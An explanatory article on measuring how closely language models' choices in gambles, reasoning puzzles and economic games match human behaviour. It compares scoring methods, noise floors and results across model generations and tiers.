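# How closely successive language models match human decisions, and how to compare them fairly

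## What does it mean for a language model to decide like a person?

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave two groups of people one problem each about money. The first group imagined having just received 1,000, then chose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of winning another 1,000 or nothing. In this group, 84 percent took the sure 500. The second group imagined having received 2,000, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and 69 percent gambled. The two problems differ only in how they are described, because after adding in the starting money, the safe option in both leaves a person with 1,500 and the gamble leaves 1,000 or 2,000 with equal chance.

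Researchers now give these gambles, and many other puzzles and games from the same tradition, to language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers release new models every few months, and a new model often answers differently from the one before it. Whether the answers are getting closer to human ones or further from them depends a good deal on which model researchers test and exactly what they ask it to do.

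### The gambles, puzzles and games

The *expected value* of a gamble is its average payoff over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the products. An even chance of 1,000 has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, the same as the sure option, so someone who cared only about expected value would have no reason to prefer one option over the other in either problem.

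*Expected utility* allows a second thousand to matter less to a person than the first. It replaces each final sum x with its worth to that person, u(x), and ranks gambles by the total of p × u(x) over the outcomes, where p is the probability of each. A cautious person, whose u flattens as wealth grows, rationally takes the sure 500. But the final sums are the same in both problems, so that person must also accept the sure loss, and no choice of u yields a preference for safety in one problem and for risk in the other.

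Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they have now, instead of judging the total they would end up with. *Diminishing sensitivity* means that each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before, and this is enough to account for the two problems. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain feels as good as its square root. A sure 500 is then worth about 22.4 and an even chance of 1,000 is worth half of 31.6, or 15.8, so people prefer the sure gain. If the amounts are losses instead, the values become −22.4 and −15.8, so people prefer the gamble.

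*Loss aversion* is the claim that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, often about twice as strongly. It plays no part in the loss problem, where both options are losses, but it explains why many people refuse an even bet to win or lose 100. *Probability weighting* is the tendency to treat small chances as if they were larger, which helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, and most preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000.

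Some tests have a right answer that doesn't depend on taste. The *Cognitive Reflection Test* consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though most people think of 10 first. The *conjunction fallacy* is the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

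In economic games, a player's payoff also depends on what other players do. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject small offers even though they lose money by doing so. In the *trust game*, one player sends money to a second player, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player may return some of it or none. In a *public goods game*, members of a group each put as much money as they like into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares equally. Each member earns the most by contributing nothing while the others contribute. In the *beauty contest*, everyone picks a number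 from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Perfect reasoners who expect the others to be perfect reasoners all choose 0. People choose much higher numbers on average, so a player who wants to beat them should choose a number above 0.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked four families of language models classic questions about preferences and beliefs. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people gave) or neither. The third category matters because a model can become less human-like without becoming more rational. For example, people tend to play safe with gains and gamble with losses, and a model that shifted to the opposite pattern would still violate expected utility theory.

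In the gain problem, 16 percent of people gambled. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes reading a model's answers either as those of one representative person, who gives the most common human response, or as random draws from the whole population. A model that always takes the sure 500 matches people on the first reading but not on the second, which requires it to gamble in about one run in six.

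### Which model is answering

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. If the prompt asks for "1" or "2", a single token can express the whole decision, and researchers can read the probability of each answer directly if the developer exposes it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that researchers can only approximate this probability for people, by repeating the question and counting the responses.

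*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance enters the sampling step. At temperature 1, the program draws from the model's probabilities as they stand. Lower settings shift probability toward the likelier options. A model that leans 70 to 30 toward the sure 500 would pick it 70 percent of the time at temperature 1, about 84 percent at 0.5, and every time at 0. The 84 percent happens to match the human figure, though the model is the same at every setting. The *choice rate*, the share of people or of repeated runs that pick a given option, therefore depends partly on the settings. Researchers cannot always control them. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, could not set the temperature for GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

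Models also differ in how they are trained. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next piece of text in very large collections of writing. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow requests and often to reason toward correct answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that this stage tends to make a model less like people. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model. Some post-trained models are *conversational models*, which answer without a long reasoning stage. Others are *reasoning models*, which have learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Asking a conversational model to think step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting, changes only the prompt, not the model. A few models can run either way, and Sun and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen 3 models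 with the thinking mode both off and on.

Three more words keep comparisons straight:

- A *generation* is one of a developer's successive main releases, such as GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.
- A *tier* is a size or price class within one generation, such as nano, mini or full.
- A *snapshot* is one fixed, dated version of a named model.

Bini and colleagues compare Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus to see what a new generation changes, and Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, with Claude 3 Opus to see what a higher tier changes. A single comparison can easily mix several differences. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) contrasts reasoning models with conversational ones, but GPT-5.1, which it classes as reasoning, and GPT-4.1, which it classes as conversational, also differ in generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are also in opposite classes, differ in tier. The paper's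 comparison of the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-30B is cleaner because both have the same size and generation.

A developer can change a model without renaming it, so it matters which snapshot, or fixed version, a study used. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for "GPT-4-Turbo (0125-preview)". Readers need the suffix to know which version was tested.

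### What the researcher asks it to do

In an *own-choice test*, the model makes its own decisions. Ge and colleagues gave each model each gamble ten times at temperature 1, then compared the choice rates with those of 360 people and of an imaginary player who always maximises expected payoff.

A *simulation test* asks the model to answer as some person would, or to estimate how a group would answer. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, the age, gender, education and income of real participants and asked which lotteries those participants had chosen.

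A *prediction test* measures how much probability the model gave to each response a real person gave, so the model does not need to produce an answer. Binz and colleagues ran this test on Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments. In one transcript, a participant has to say whether strings of letters are English words, and wrongly rejects "seaplane". A model does well on that item if it assigned a high probability to this wrong answer.

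A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, even for a single gamble. In the loss problem, 69 percent of people gambled. Asked what it would do itself, an imaginary model accepts the sure loss of 500 in ten runs out of ten, so it fails the own-choice test. Asked what share of people would gamble, it answers 70 percent, perhaps because its training text includes many accounts of prospect theory, and gets a nearly perfect score on the simulation test. Given the transcripts, it assigns the gamble a probability of 95 percent for every participant. This matches the majority's choice but gives a probability of only 5 percent to the choice that 31 percent of people made. The scoring that Binz and colleagues use penalizes confident errors heavily, so the model would do worse than a coin toss.

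Published studies do not all classify these tests the same way. Liu and colleagues gave models nearly 10,000 gambles in three wordings, which asked them to predict one participant's choice, estimate the proportion of participants choosing each option, or say what "you" would choose. They describe the "you" wording as simulating people, though by the definitions above it is an own-choice test. The results were similar under all three wordings, so the label may not have mattered much for those 2024 models.

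That may not hold elsewhere. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares a model's choices with the choice probabilities it states when prompted, and finds that the two imply markedly different demand curves. It concludes that stated probabilities cannot replace the ones behind the choices. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) studies survey opinions rather than gambles. It uses stated distributions because earlier work found that they estimate human opinion better than the model's token probabilities, which are concentrated on a few answers. These findings are compatible because a model's stated percentages can describe people fairly well even if they poorly predict what the model itself will pick.

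Even when a model's choices match people's, its reasons may differ. Sun and colleagues offered 12 models a choice between standard and premium versions of a product, such as a jar of jam, in a setting that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. Like people, all 12 chose the premium version more often when the setting suggested a treat. According to the theory being tested, a treat setting leads people to give more weight to quality and less to price. None of the ten models that could be checked for this reliably showed both changes. This may not matter much to someone who only needs to know how often people buy the premium jam, but it matters to anyone who wants to apply the result to a situation in which no one has tested people.

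### Who wants a match

Social scientists could use a model that decides as people do. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the hope that "silicon samples", models answering in place of participants, could relieve behavioural science of high data-collection costs, small samples and findings that fail to replicate. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* adds experiments that would be infeasible or unethical with people. Binz and colleagues also suggest practical uses, such as simulating patients to train psychiatrists or forecasting how the public will respond to a policy before a government adopts it. All these uses require the model to reproduce human mistakes. For example, a researcher can't find out which framing misleads the public by testing it on a simulated public that is never misled.

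A model that shares people's biases can give them bad advice. Suppose a customer wants to know whether a warranty is worth its price. If the model overweights a 1-in-1,000 breakdown just as the customer does, its advice will reinforce the customer's bias. But a model that simply maximised expected payoff could also serve the customer badly, since a preference for safety is legitimate and compatible with expected utility. The model should avoid the conjunction error in the Linda problem but respect the customer's attitude to risk, and no single score for resemblance to people can measure both.

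"Human-like" therefore describes resemblance here and does not imply praise. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) argues that how much resemblance a study needs depends on its claim: a claim about people needs evidence that the model matches them, while in a study of AI behaviour in its own right, a departure from human findings is as informative as a match. In practice, the same models have to serve both purposes. Binz and colleagues observe that most studies that use models as stand-ins for people rely on post-trained ones because these are accessible and easy to prompt. Developers mostly build those models to give correct answers.

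## How is closeness to human behaviour measured?

Suppose people face four problems, each a choice between a gamble and a sure sum, and pick the gamble at rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Over many runs, an older model picks it at rates of 0.52, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.45. A newer model always gambles on the first two problems and never on the last two. Which model is closer to people depends on the score used.

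| Score | Older model | Newer model | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers matched | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Newer |
| Correlation of choice rates | 0.45 | 0.89 | Newer |
| Mean squared error | 0.044 | 0.10 | Older |
| Mean Wasserstein distance | 0.20 | 0.30 | Older |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.68 | 1.39 (at rates of 0.99 and 0.01) | Older |
| Model spread divided by human spread | 1.13 | 0 | Older |

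### Scores for choice rates

The simplest score counts the problems on which the model's more frequent choice matches the majority's. The older model fails on the second and third problems, where it slightly favours the minority's choice. Under this score, choosing an option with probability 0.52 counts the same as choosing it with probability 1. The score also treats all wrong answers alike. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a survey question that most people answer with "somewhat likely". A model that favours "very likely" and one that favours "very unlikely" both score zero, although "very likely" is much closer to the majority's answer.

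*Mean squared error* (MSE) compares the rates themselves. If h is the human rate on a problem, m the model's rate and n the number of problems,

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (m − h)².

The older model misses by 0.28, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.25, for a mean squared error of 0.044. The newer one misses by 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for a mean squared error of 0.10. Squaring makes large misses count disproportionately, so the score favours a model that stays near the middle. A coin toss on every problem would get 0.05, almost as good as the older model.

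*Correlation* measures whether the model's rates rise and fall with the human ones:

r = Σ (m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √[Σ (m − m̄)² × Σ (h − h̄)²],

where m̄ and h̄ are the averages over all problems. A value of 1 means that the two sets of rates lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The newer model does well because it gambles where people tend to gamble. But correlation ignores the level and the size of the changes. A model that gambled at rates of 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.32 would get a perfect 1, though it never prefers the gamble and hardly reacts to the problem.

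Ge and colleagues report both scores and treat correlation as the main one, because they want to know whether a model's choices shift with the context as people's do. In their data, the two scores usually led to the same conclusion about how well a theory fitted, but in the four-problem example they lead to opposite conclusions.

Some benchmarks rescale the error so that a naive guess scores zero. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, use

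S = 100 × (1 − Σ|P − Q| / Σ|P − U|),

where P is the human distribution over the answers, Q is the model's and U gives every answer the same probability. A perfect match scores 100. If the gaps in the example are added up over all four problems, the older model's total is 0.8, exactly the same as for a uniform guess, so it scores 0. The newer model's total is 1.2 and it scores −50. The older model still wins, but only by being as uninformative as a coin.

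### Scores for distributions and single responses

Many decisions have more than two possible answers, and the answers have an order. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest amount of moving that turns one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. For answers numbered in order, Suh and colleagues compute it as

W = Σ |F_H(i) − F_M(i)|,

where F_H(i) is the share of people who gave answer i or a lower one, and F_M(i) is the same share for the model. With two options it is just the difference between the choice rates.

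If half of the proposers in an ultimatum game offer 30 out of 100 and half offer 50, a model that always offers 40 has the right average, but all of its probability has to move by 10, so W is 10. A model that always offers 50 matches half of the people exactly, but half of its probability has to move by 20, so its W is also 10. W alone doesn't distinguish these two failures. It is also in the units of the decision, so *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) converts the choices in every economic game to a scale from 0 to 100 before averaging.

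Binz and colleagues score their prediction test on Psych-201 by *negative log-likelihood* (NLL). This is the average of −ln p over all responses, where p is the probability that the model gave to a person's actual response. Lower is better. On a two-option problem, a coin toss gives each option a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 2, or 0.693. The older model scores 0.682, slightly better than the coin toss. The newer model's score is infinite because it gives zero probability to choices that many people made. If it gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead, it would still score 1.39, about twice the coin toss's score.

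No model can reach zero here, because people disagree with one another. Someone who knew the four human rates exactly would still score 0.587. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls this remainder the *irreducible error*, the error of the best possible prediction from the information available. It leads to a measure that *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* writes as

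completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best possible error).

The older model is about 10 percent complete with the coin toss as the baseline. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses a simpler scale, (ln k − NLL) / ln k, where k is the number of options. On that scale the older model captures 1.6 percent of the available information, but even perfect knowledge of the four rates would capture only 15 percent. The scale needs a definite k, and the paper left out a task in which people answered with a slider.

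The lowest possible error depends on what information the predictor has. Psych-201 transcripts contain whole sessions, so if a participant has gambled on every problem so far, a model can use those choices to adjust its prediction. Its error could then fall below 0.587.

A model can have a poor log-likelihood because it favours the wrong answers or because it favours the right ones too confidently, as the newer model does. Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence alone explained why post-trained models scored worse than base models. If it did, the most probable answer would stay the same, and post-trained models would predict people's choices at least as accurately as base models. They were less accurate, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Reporting accuracy alongside log-likelihood is an easy way to separate the two causes.

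The way researchers obtain a model's distribution also affects the score. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models but ask post-trained models to state percentages, because each kind does better that way. A comparison between the two kinds can therefore reflect the difference in method as well as the difference between the models. Huang and colleagues tried both repeated sampling and stated percentages on the same models, and the two rankings correlated only moderately (0.51).

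### Fitted parameters

Researchers can also fit a theory to the choices and compare its parameters with those of people. A common version of prospect theory assigns a value V to each option and converts the difference into a choice rate:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))).

The parameter β measures decisiveness, from random choice near 0 to always choosing the higher-valued option when β is very high. The loss aversion parameter, λ, multiplies the value of every loss. This method is attractive because its results are easy to interpret, such as a finding that people and a model both have a λ of 2.

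However, different parameter values can predict the same choices. If both options contain only losses, λ multiplies every value, so only the product λ × β affects the choice rate. A λ of 2 with a β of 1 gives the same predictions as a λ of 1 with a β of 2. Ge and colleagues therefore fitted separate values of β for gains and losses, and used the ratio of the loss β to the gain β as a substitute measure of loss aversion.

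If a model always picks the same option, the fit pushes β towards whatever limit the researcher has set, which was 1,000 in this study, so the exact value is not very informative about the model. Parameters are also only worth comparing if the theory describes the choices well, so Ge and colleagues tested the fit on choices they had not used for fitting.

### How an average can hide lost variety

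Huang and colleagues measure the two failures in the ultimatum example separately. The first measure is the model's standard deviation divided by the human one, σ_model / σ_human, where 1 means equal spread. The second is the gap between the averages divided by the human standard deviation, |μ_model − μ_human| / σ_human, where 0 means equal averages. The model that always offers 40 gets 0 on both, because its offers never vary and their average matches the human one. In their tests, leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53 to 70 percent of the human spread.

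A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee a good match either. The older model in the four-problem example slightly exceeds the human spread because its choices are close to coin tosses. The spreads also have different sources. People differ from one another, while a model's answers vary because of random sampling, and a researcher can increase that variation by raising the temperature.

Predicting individuals also conflicts with reproducing a group. If 60 percent of people gamble, a model that always predicts the gamble is right about 60 percent of them. A model that predicts the gamble 60 percent of the time matches the group's split, but is right about only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of people. So when nothing distinguishes one participant from another, the most accurate individual predictions are all the same. A developer who trains a model to be right as often as possible should expect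 its predictions to lose some of their variety.

The last common test is whether a model reproduces a published effect, for example that a change in wording raises the average order. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, used both this test and the Wasserstein distance. They gave 11 models nine experiments from operations management, on decisions such as how much stock to order or what to bid in an auction. Several teams had recently rerun these experiments with people. An effect counted as reproduced if the model's data showed it in the same direction and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If an experiment had two hypotheses, the model had to meet this standard for both.

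Larger models did better. Among Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the version with 7 billion parameters reproduced three of the nine experiments, the 14-billion version four, and the 32- and 72-billion versions seven each. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newer versions also tend to do better, though the evidence for this is more limited. GPT-4 reproduced six experiments and GPT-3.5 five, but GPT-4o mini, a newer model from a lower tier than GPT-4, reproduced four.

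Passing an experiment did not mean matching the distribution of human decisions, and one that most models passed shows why. Participants decide how many units to stock when demand is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300. Each unit sells for 12, and unsold units are worthless. The most profitable order is 225 if a unit costs 3 and 75 if it costs 9. People order too few when the cost is 3 and too many when it is 9, so a model passes if its average order is below 225 in the first case and above 75 in the second.

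GPT-3.5 ordered an average of 147 and 144 units of the two products, passing both tests while hardly distinguishing between the products. GPT-4 ordered 184 and 171 and also passed, but its orders for the profitable product were further from the human ones, with a Wasserstein distance of 85 units against 49 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-3.5 in only a little over half of the decisions measured in the nine experiments.

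The models' decisions often differed from people's mainly because they varied less. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one of the stronger models, differences in spread accounted for more than 70 percent of the distance from human behaviour in four of the nine experiments. Even strong models concentrated their stock orders on a few values, while people's orders ranged widely. A company that used such a model to plan its warehouses might predict the average order correctly and still be unprepared for managers who order far too much or too little.

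Two easy remedies helped only partly. Asking Llama to explain its reasoning first mostly moved the average of its answers and did little to improve their spread. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings helped more reliably, but at a temperature of 1.5 some of Llama's auction answers became so absurd that the distance reached 6 × 10²⁰. The better settings were also found by comparing the output with the human answers, so they would need to be tested on new experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so their results can't show whether those models have the same problem.

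Passing an effect test also depends on sample size. With enough runs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, so a model can pass because a researcher ran it more often. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by collecting equal numbers of model and human responses.

### The human noise floor

Two groups of people from the same population won't choose at exactly the same rates. The distance expected between them is the *human noise floor*, and a model whose score is at or below it can't be told apart from another group of people.

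If two groups each have n people and the same true choice rate p, each group's observed rate has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. The floor is the expected squared difference between the two observed rates, 2p(1 − p)/n, which averages 0.4/n over the four problems. With 100 people per group, the floor is 0.004, and the older model's error of 0.044 is 11 times as large. With ten people per group, the floor is 0.04, so the older model's error would be almost the same as that of a second group of people, even though the model does little better than a coin flip.

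Most scores have no such simple formula, so researchers resample the human data instead, a method called *bootstrapping*. Suh and colleagues did it this way for opinion surveys:

1. From the people in a group, they drew a new sample of the same size at random. They put each person back after the draw, so some appeared several times and others not at all.
2. They kept all of a person's answers together, because one person's answers to different questions are related.
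3. They calculated the new sample's answer distribution for every question, using the survey's weights.
4. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the new sample and the original data, averaged over the questions.
5. They repeated this 1,000 times and reported the average and the range that contained 95 percent of the results.

The resulting floor was 0.031, while a uniform guess scored 0.178. The best model after training on survey data scored 0.094, a little over half of the way from a uniform guess to the floor. That score would be hard to interpret without the floor. The floor also varied between groups, from 0.013 for people aged 65 and over to 0.083 for Orthodox Christians, so using a single floor would make models look worse at imitating groups with noisier data. Huang and colleagues used the same method and found that the best score on each task was on average 4.6 times the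 floor.

This procedure compares a resample with the data it came from, so it captures the sampling error of only one group. For squared error, it gives 0.2/n in the four-problem example, half the two-group value. The lower value is the right target for a model that predicts the population's rates exactly, and the two-group value for a second group of people. Studies should state which they use. Zhang and colleagues directly compared separate human datasets from different sites, which also captures real differences between the sites that resampling one dataset would miss.

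Noise in human answers puts a ceiling on how strongly a model's answers can correlate with them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how people and models understand abstract words, split its participants into random halves 1,000 times and correlated the answers of the two halves. Half a group gives noisier results than the whole group, so the study then used the Spearman–Brown formula, r_full = 2r / (1 + r), to estimate the correlation for full-size groups, which was 0.924. A model could in principle score higher than 0.924, since its answers need not contain sampling noise. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies judgments of images, takes the square root of the corrected correlation as the ceiling. For a corrected correlation of 0.924, that ceiling is 0.96.

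*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates one ceiling from how well a typical rater agrees with the average of the others, and another from the reliability of the average itself. The first, which compares the model with a single person, is easier to pass because the model lacks any one person's quirks. Headlines that call a model "more human than humans" may mean only that it passed the first ceiling.

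### Which people, and what they saw

A low noise floor shows only that the human sample was large and consistent, not that it was the right sample. Ge and colleagues recruited their 360 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and treated them as one population. The 20 datasets in SimBench cover more than 130 countries, but they mix crowdworkers, internet volunteers and representative national surveys, so the collection represents no single population. A model could move closer to American crowdworkers and further from everyone else, and researchers wouldn't be able to detect this with only one of these samples.

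The human data may also be old. The economic games in BehaviorBench come from 2015 to 2023, while the models it tests include some from July 2026. If people's behaviour has changed since the games were played, a newer model trained on newer text could become more like people today and still score lower. This seems unlikely to matter much for some effects, since the recent reruns of the operations experiments agreed with findings from the previous two decades. But the distribution of people's decisions can change even when an effect stays the same, just as a model can reproduce an effect without reproducing the distribution.

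Payment is harder to match. Kahneman and Tversky's participants only imagined the money in their problems. Ge and colleagues paid theirs an average of $24 an hour for their time, which doesn't by itself make a bad gamble cost them money. The instructions for one of the stock-ordering experiments promised a bonus that depended on the final balance. Zhang and colleagues kept this sentence in the prompt, although a model has no use for a bonus. A difference between the model and people could therefore come from the missing incentive as well as from how each makes decisions.

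Finally, researchers often give models different wording from what human participants saw. Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o lightly rewrite survey questions that made little sense outside the original questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues turned figures into text, limited answers to 300 words and told the model to act as a manager and maximise profit. These changes are reasonable, but an instruction to maximise profit could push a model towards the textbook answer. Psych-201 stays closer to the original experiments by giving the model the participant's instructions and everything from earlier in the session, though only as text.

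## Have newer models stopped making human reasoning errors?

The earliest GPT models rarely made human reasoning errors, because they could hardly understand the questions. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave 200 short problems to a series of models ending with GPT-4. Of these, 150 were new versions of Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles, such as the bat-and-ball problem, written so that models could not repeat a famous answer. The other 50 were *semantic illusions*, questions with a hidden false assumption. For example, people often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

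The study sorts answers into correct ones, intuitive errors (the tempting wrong answer) and everything else. On the 150 puzzles, intuitive errors made up less than 5 percent of answers from GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of GPT-3, 21 percent from a mid-sized GPT-3, and 70 to 90 percent from the largest versions. The trend reversed with ChatGPT, which made fewer intuitive errors. The published version of the study also includes 455 people.

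| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

GPT-3 fell for the traps far more often than people did, but its mix of answers was still the closest to theirs among the three models. A third of its answers would have to change category to match the human distribution, compared with 40 percent for ChatGPT-3.5 and 58 percent for ChatGPT-4. The semantic illusions showed the same reversal. GPT-3 fell for 72 percent of them, while ChatGPT-3.5 answered 74 percent correctly and ChatGPT-4 answered 88 percent correctly.

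GPT-3's errors did not come from weak arithmetic. It solved all of the bat-and-ball puzzles when Hagendorff and Fabi removed the misleading "more than" phrase, which also made the puzzles simpler.

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, which could explain why they did better. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, the models stopped doing this. ChatGPT-3.5 still did about as well as before, while ChatGPT-4 fell from 95 to 88 percent correct and its intuitive errors rose from 0 to 10 percent. Written reasoning therefore helped a little, but most of the improvement remained without it. Telling GPT-3 to use algebra cut its intuitive errors from 80 to 29 percent, but only 28 percent of its answers were then correct, because many of the intuitive errors were replaced by less human ones.

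In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve classic tasks, ten times each, and found a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 gave the typical human wrong answer in 22 percent of runs and some other wrong answer in 44 percent. For GPT-4, the figures were 4 and 15 percent. However, they also count a correct answer with sound reasoning as human-like, which makes GPT-4 the most human-like of the seven models, at 73 percent. Bini and colleagues' scheme would class those correct answers as rational instead, and GPT-4 would look less human-like than GPT-3.5.

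A model may also avoid traps if it rejects obvious answers by default. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) checks for this with control versions of the 150 puzzles, written so that the intuitive answer is right. It reports that an AI system called Jev got 99 percent of the original puzzles and 96 percent of the controls right, so Jev was not just rejecting obvious answers. Two OpenAI models did much worse on a similar check. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 94 percent of riddles but only 47 percent of versions with no trick in them. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 91 and 44 percent, and on most of the versions without a trick it still reasoned as if there were one.

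### Beliefs and preferences

The puzzles above have right answers, but many problems in decision research are partly matters of taste. Bini and colleagues tested both kinds. Ten of their sixteen questions concern beliefs. Three of these test whether a model ignores sample size, and the others cover errors such as the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy (expecting a run of one outcome to be followed by the other) and overconfidence. The other six questions concern preferences:

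- diminishing sensitivity, loss aversion and probability weighting, the three parts of prospect theory
- narrow framing, which means judging each gamble separately when their combined result is what counts
- ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones
- hyperbolic discounting, which means being more impatient about a delay that starts now than about an equal delay later on.

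The study tested a leading model, a smaller version and an older one from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). All date from 2022 to 2024. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. The study compared these answers with the most common wrong answer people gave in the original experiments.

On the belief questions, newer and larger models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so on eight each, and Llama 3 70B on five. On the preference questions, newer and larger models were more human-like. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on five, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three each.

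Averaged over the four families, the leading models gave rational answers to belief questions 41 percentage points more often than the older ones, and human-like answers 33 points less often. On preference questions, they gave human-like answers 27 points more often and rational ones 23 points less often. Large models differed from small ones in the same directions, although the increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant. The size comparison is also imperfect because it treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o came out a year later.

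The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of questions, and only six tested preferences. Running each question 100 times adds little, because the models mostly repeated themselves. In 18 of the 24 pairings of a leading model with a preference question, all 100 answers fell into the same category. The 27-point increase on the preference questions has a standard error of about 13 points. With the usual margin of two standard errors, the range stays just above zero, but that margin assumes many questions. A common correction for having only six widens the margin to about 2.6 standard errors, which gives a range of −5 to 60 points. The same correction for the ten belief questions gives their 41-point increase a range of 13 to 69. The shift towards rational beliefs is therefore fairly solid for these models, while the shift towards human preferences is only suggestive.

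The scoring of the preference questions may also make older models look more rational than they were. In the two problems about 500 and 1,000 that opened the first section, the prompt lists the sure option second both times, and choosing it both times counts as rational. A weak model that favoured the second option would get full marks. If some older models did this, newer ones would seem to have become more human by comparison. Reversing the order of the options would test this.

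Calling some of the leading models' answers "human-like" also overstates the resemblance. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each showed the human pattern on those two problems in all 100 runs, although only 69 percent of people gambled on the loss. On probability weighting, none of the four leading models gave the human answer even once.

Bini and colleagues also tried two tasks closer to finance, on the six models that could read charts. In one, a model sees a series of numbers and forecasts the next ones. The series follows

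x_t = ρ × x_(t−1) + random noise,

where ρ measures how much of the last value carries over. People forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, so they expect a high value to be followed by another high one too often. The small models did the same. The large ones came close to the true ρ when forecasting one step ahead, but made the human error when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling the large models the exact process made their one-step forecasts more biased, whereas people's forecasts do not change when they get this information.

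In the other task, a model sees a stock's price over a year and decides how much to invest. People invest more when the visually striking parts of the chart show gains. The study reports that large models depended more on this feature than small ones did, which fits the trend in preferences. But the small models tended to do the opposite of people. On one of the study's two measures, only Claude 3 Opus invested more in such stocks, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were just closer to ignoring the feature than the small models were.

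Simple instructions changed the models' answers much less than a new generation did. Telling the models to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about 4 points on preference questions and 3 points on belief questions. Telling them to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by about 4 points on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions. Adding a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility did not help.

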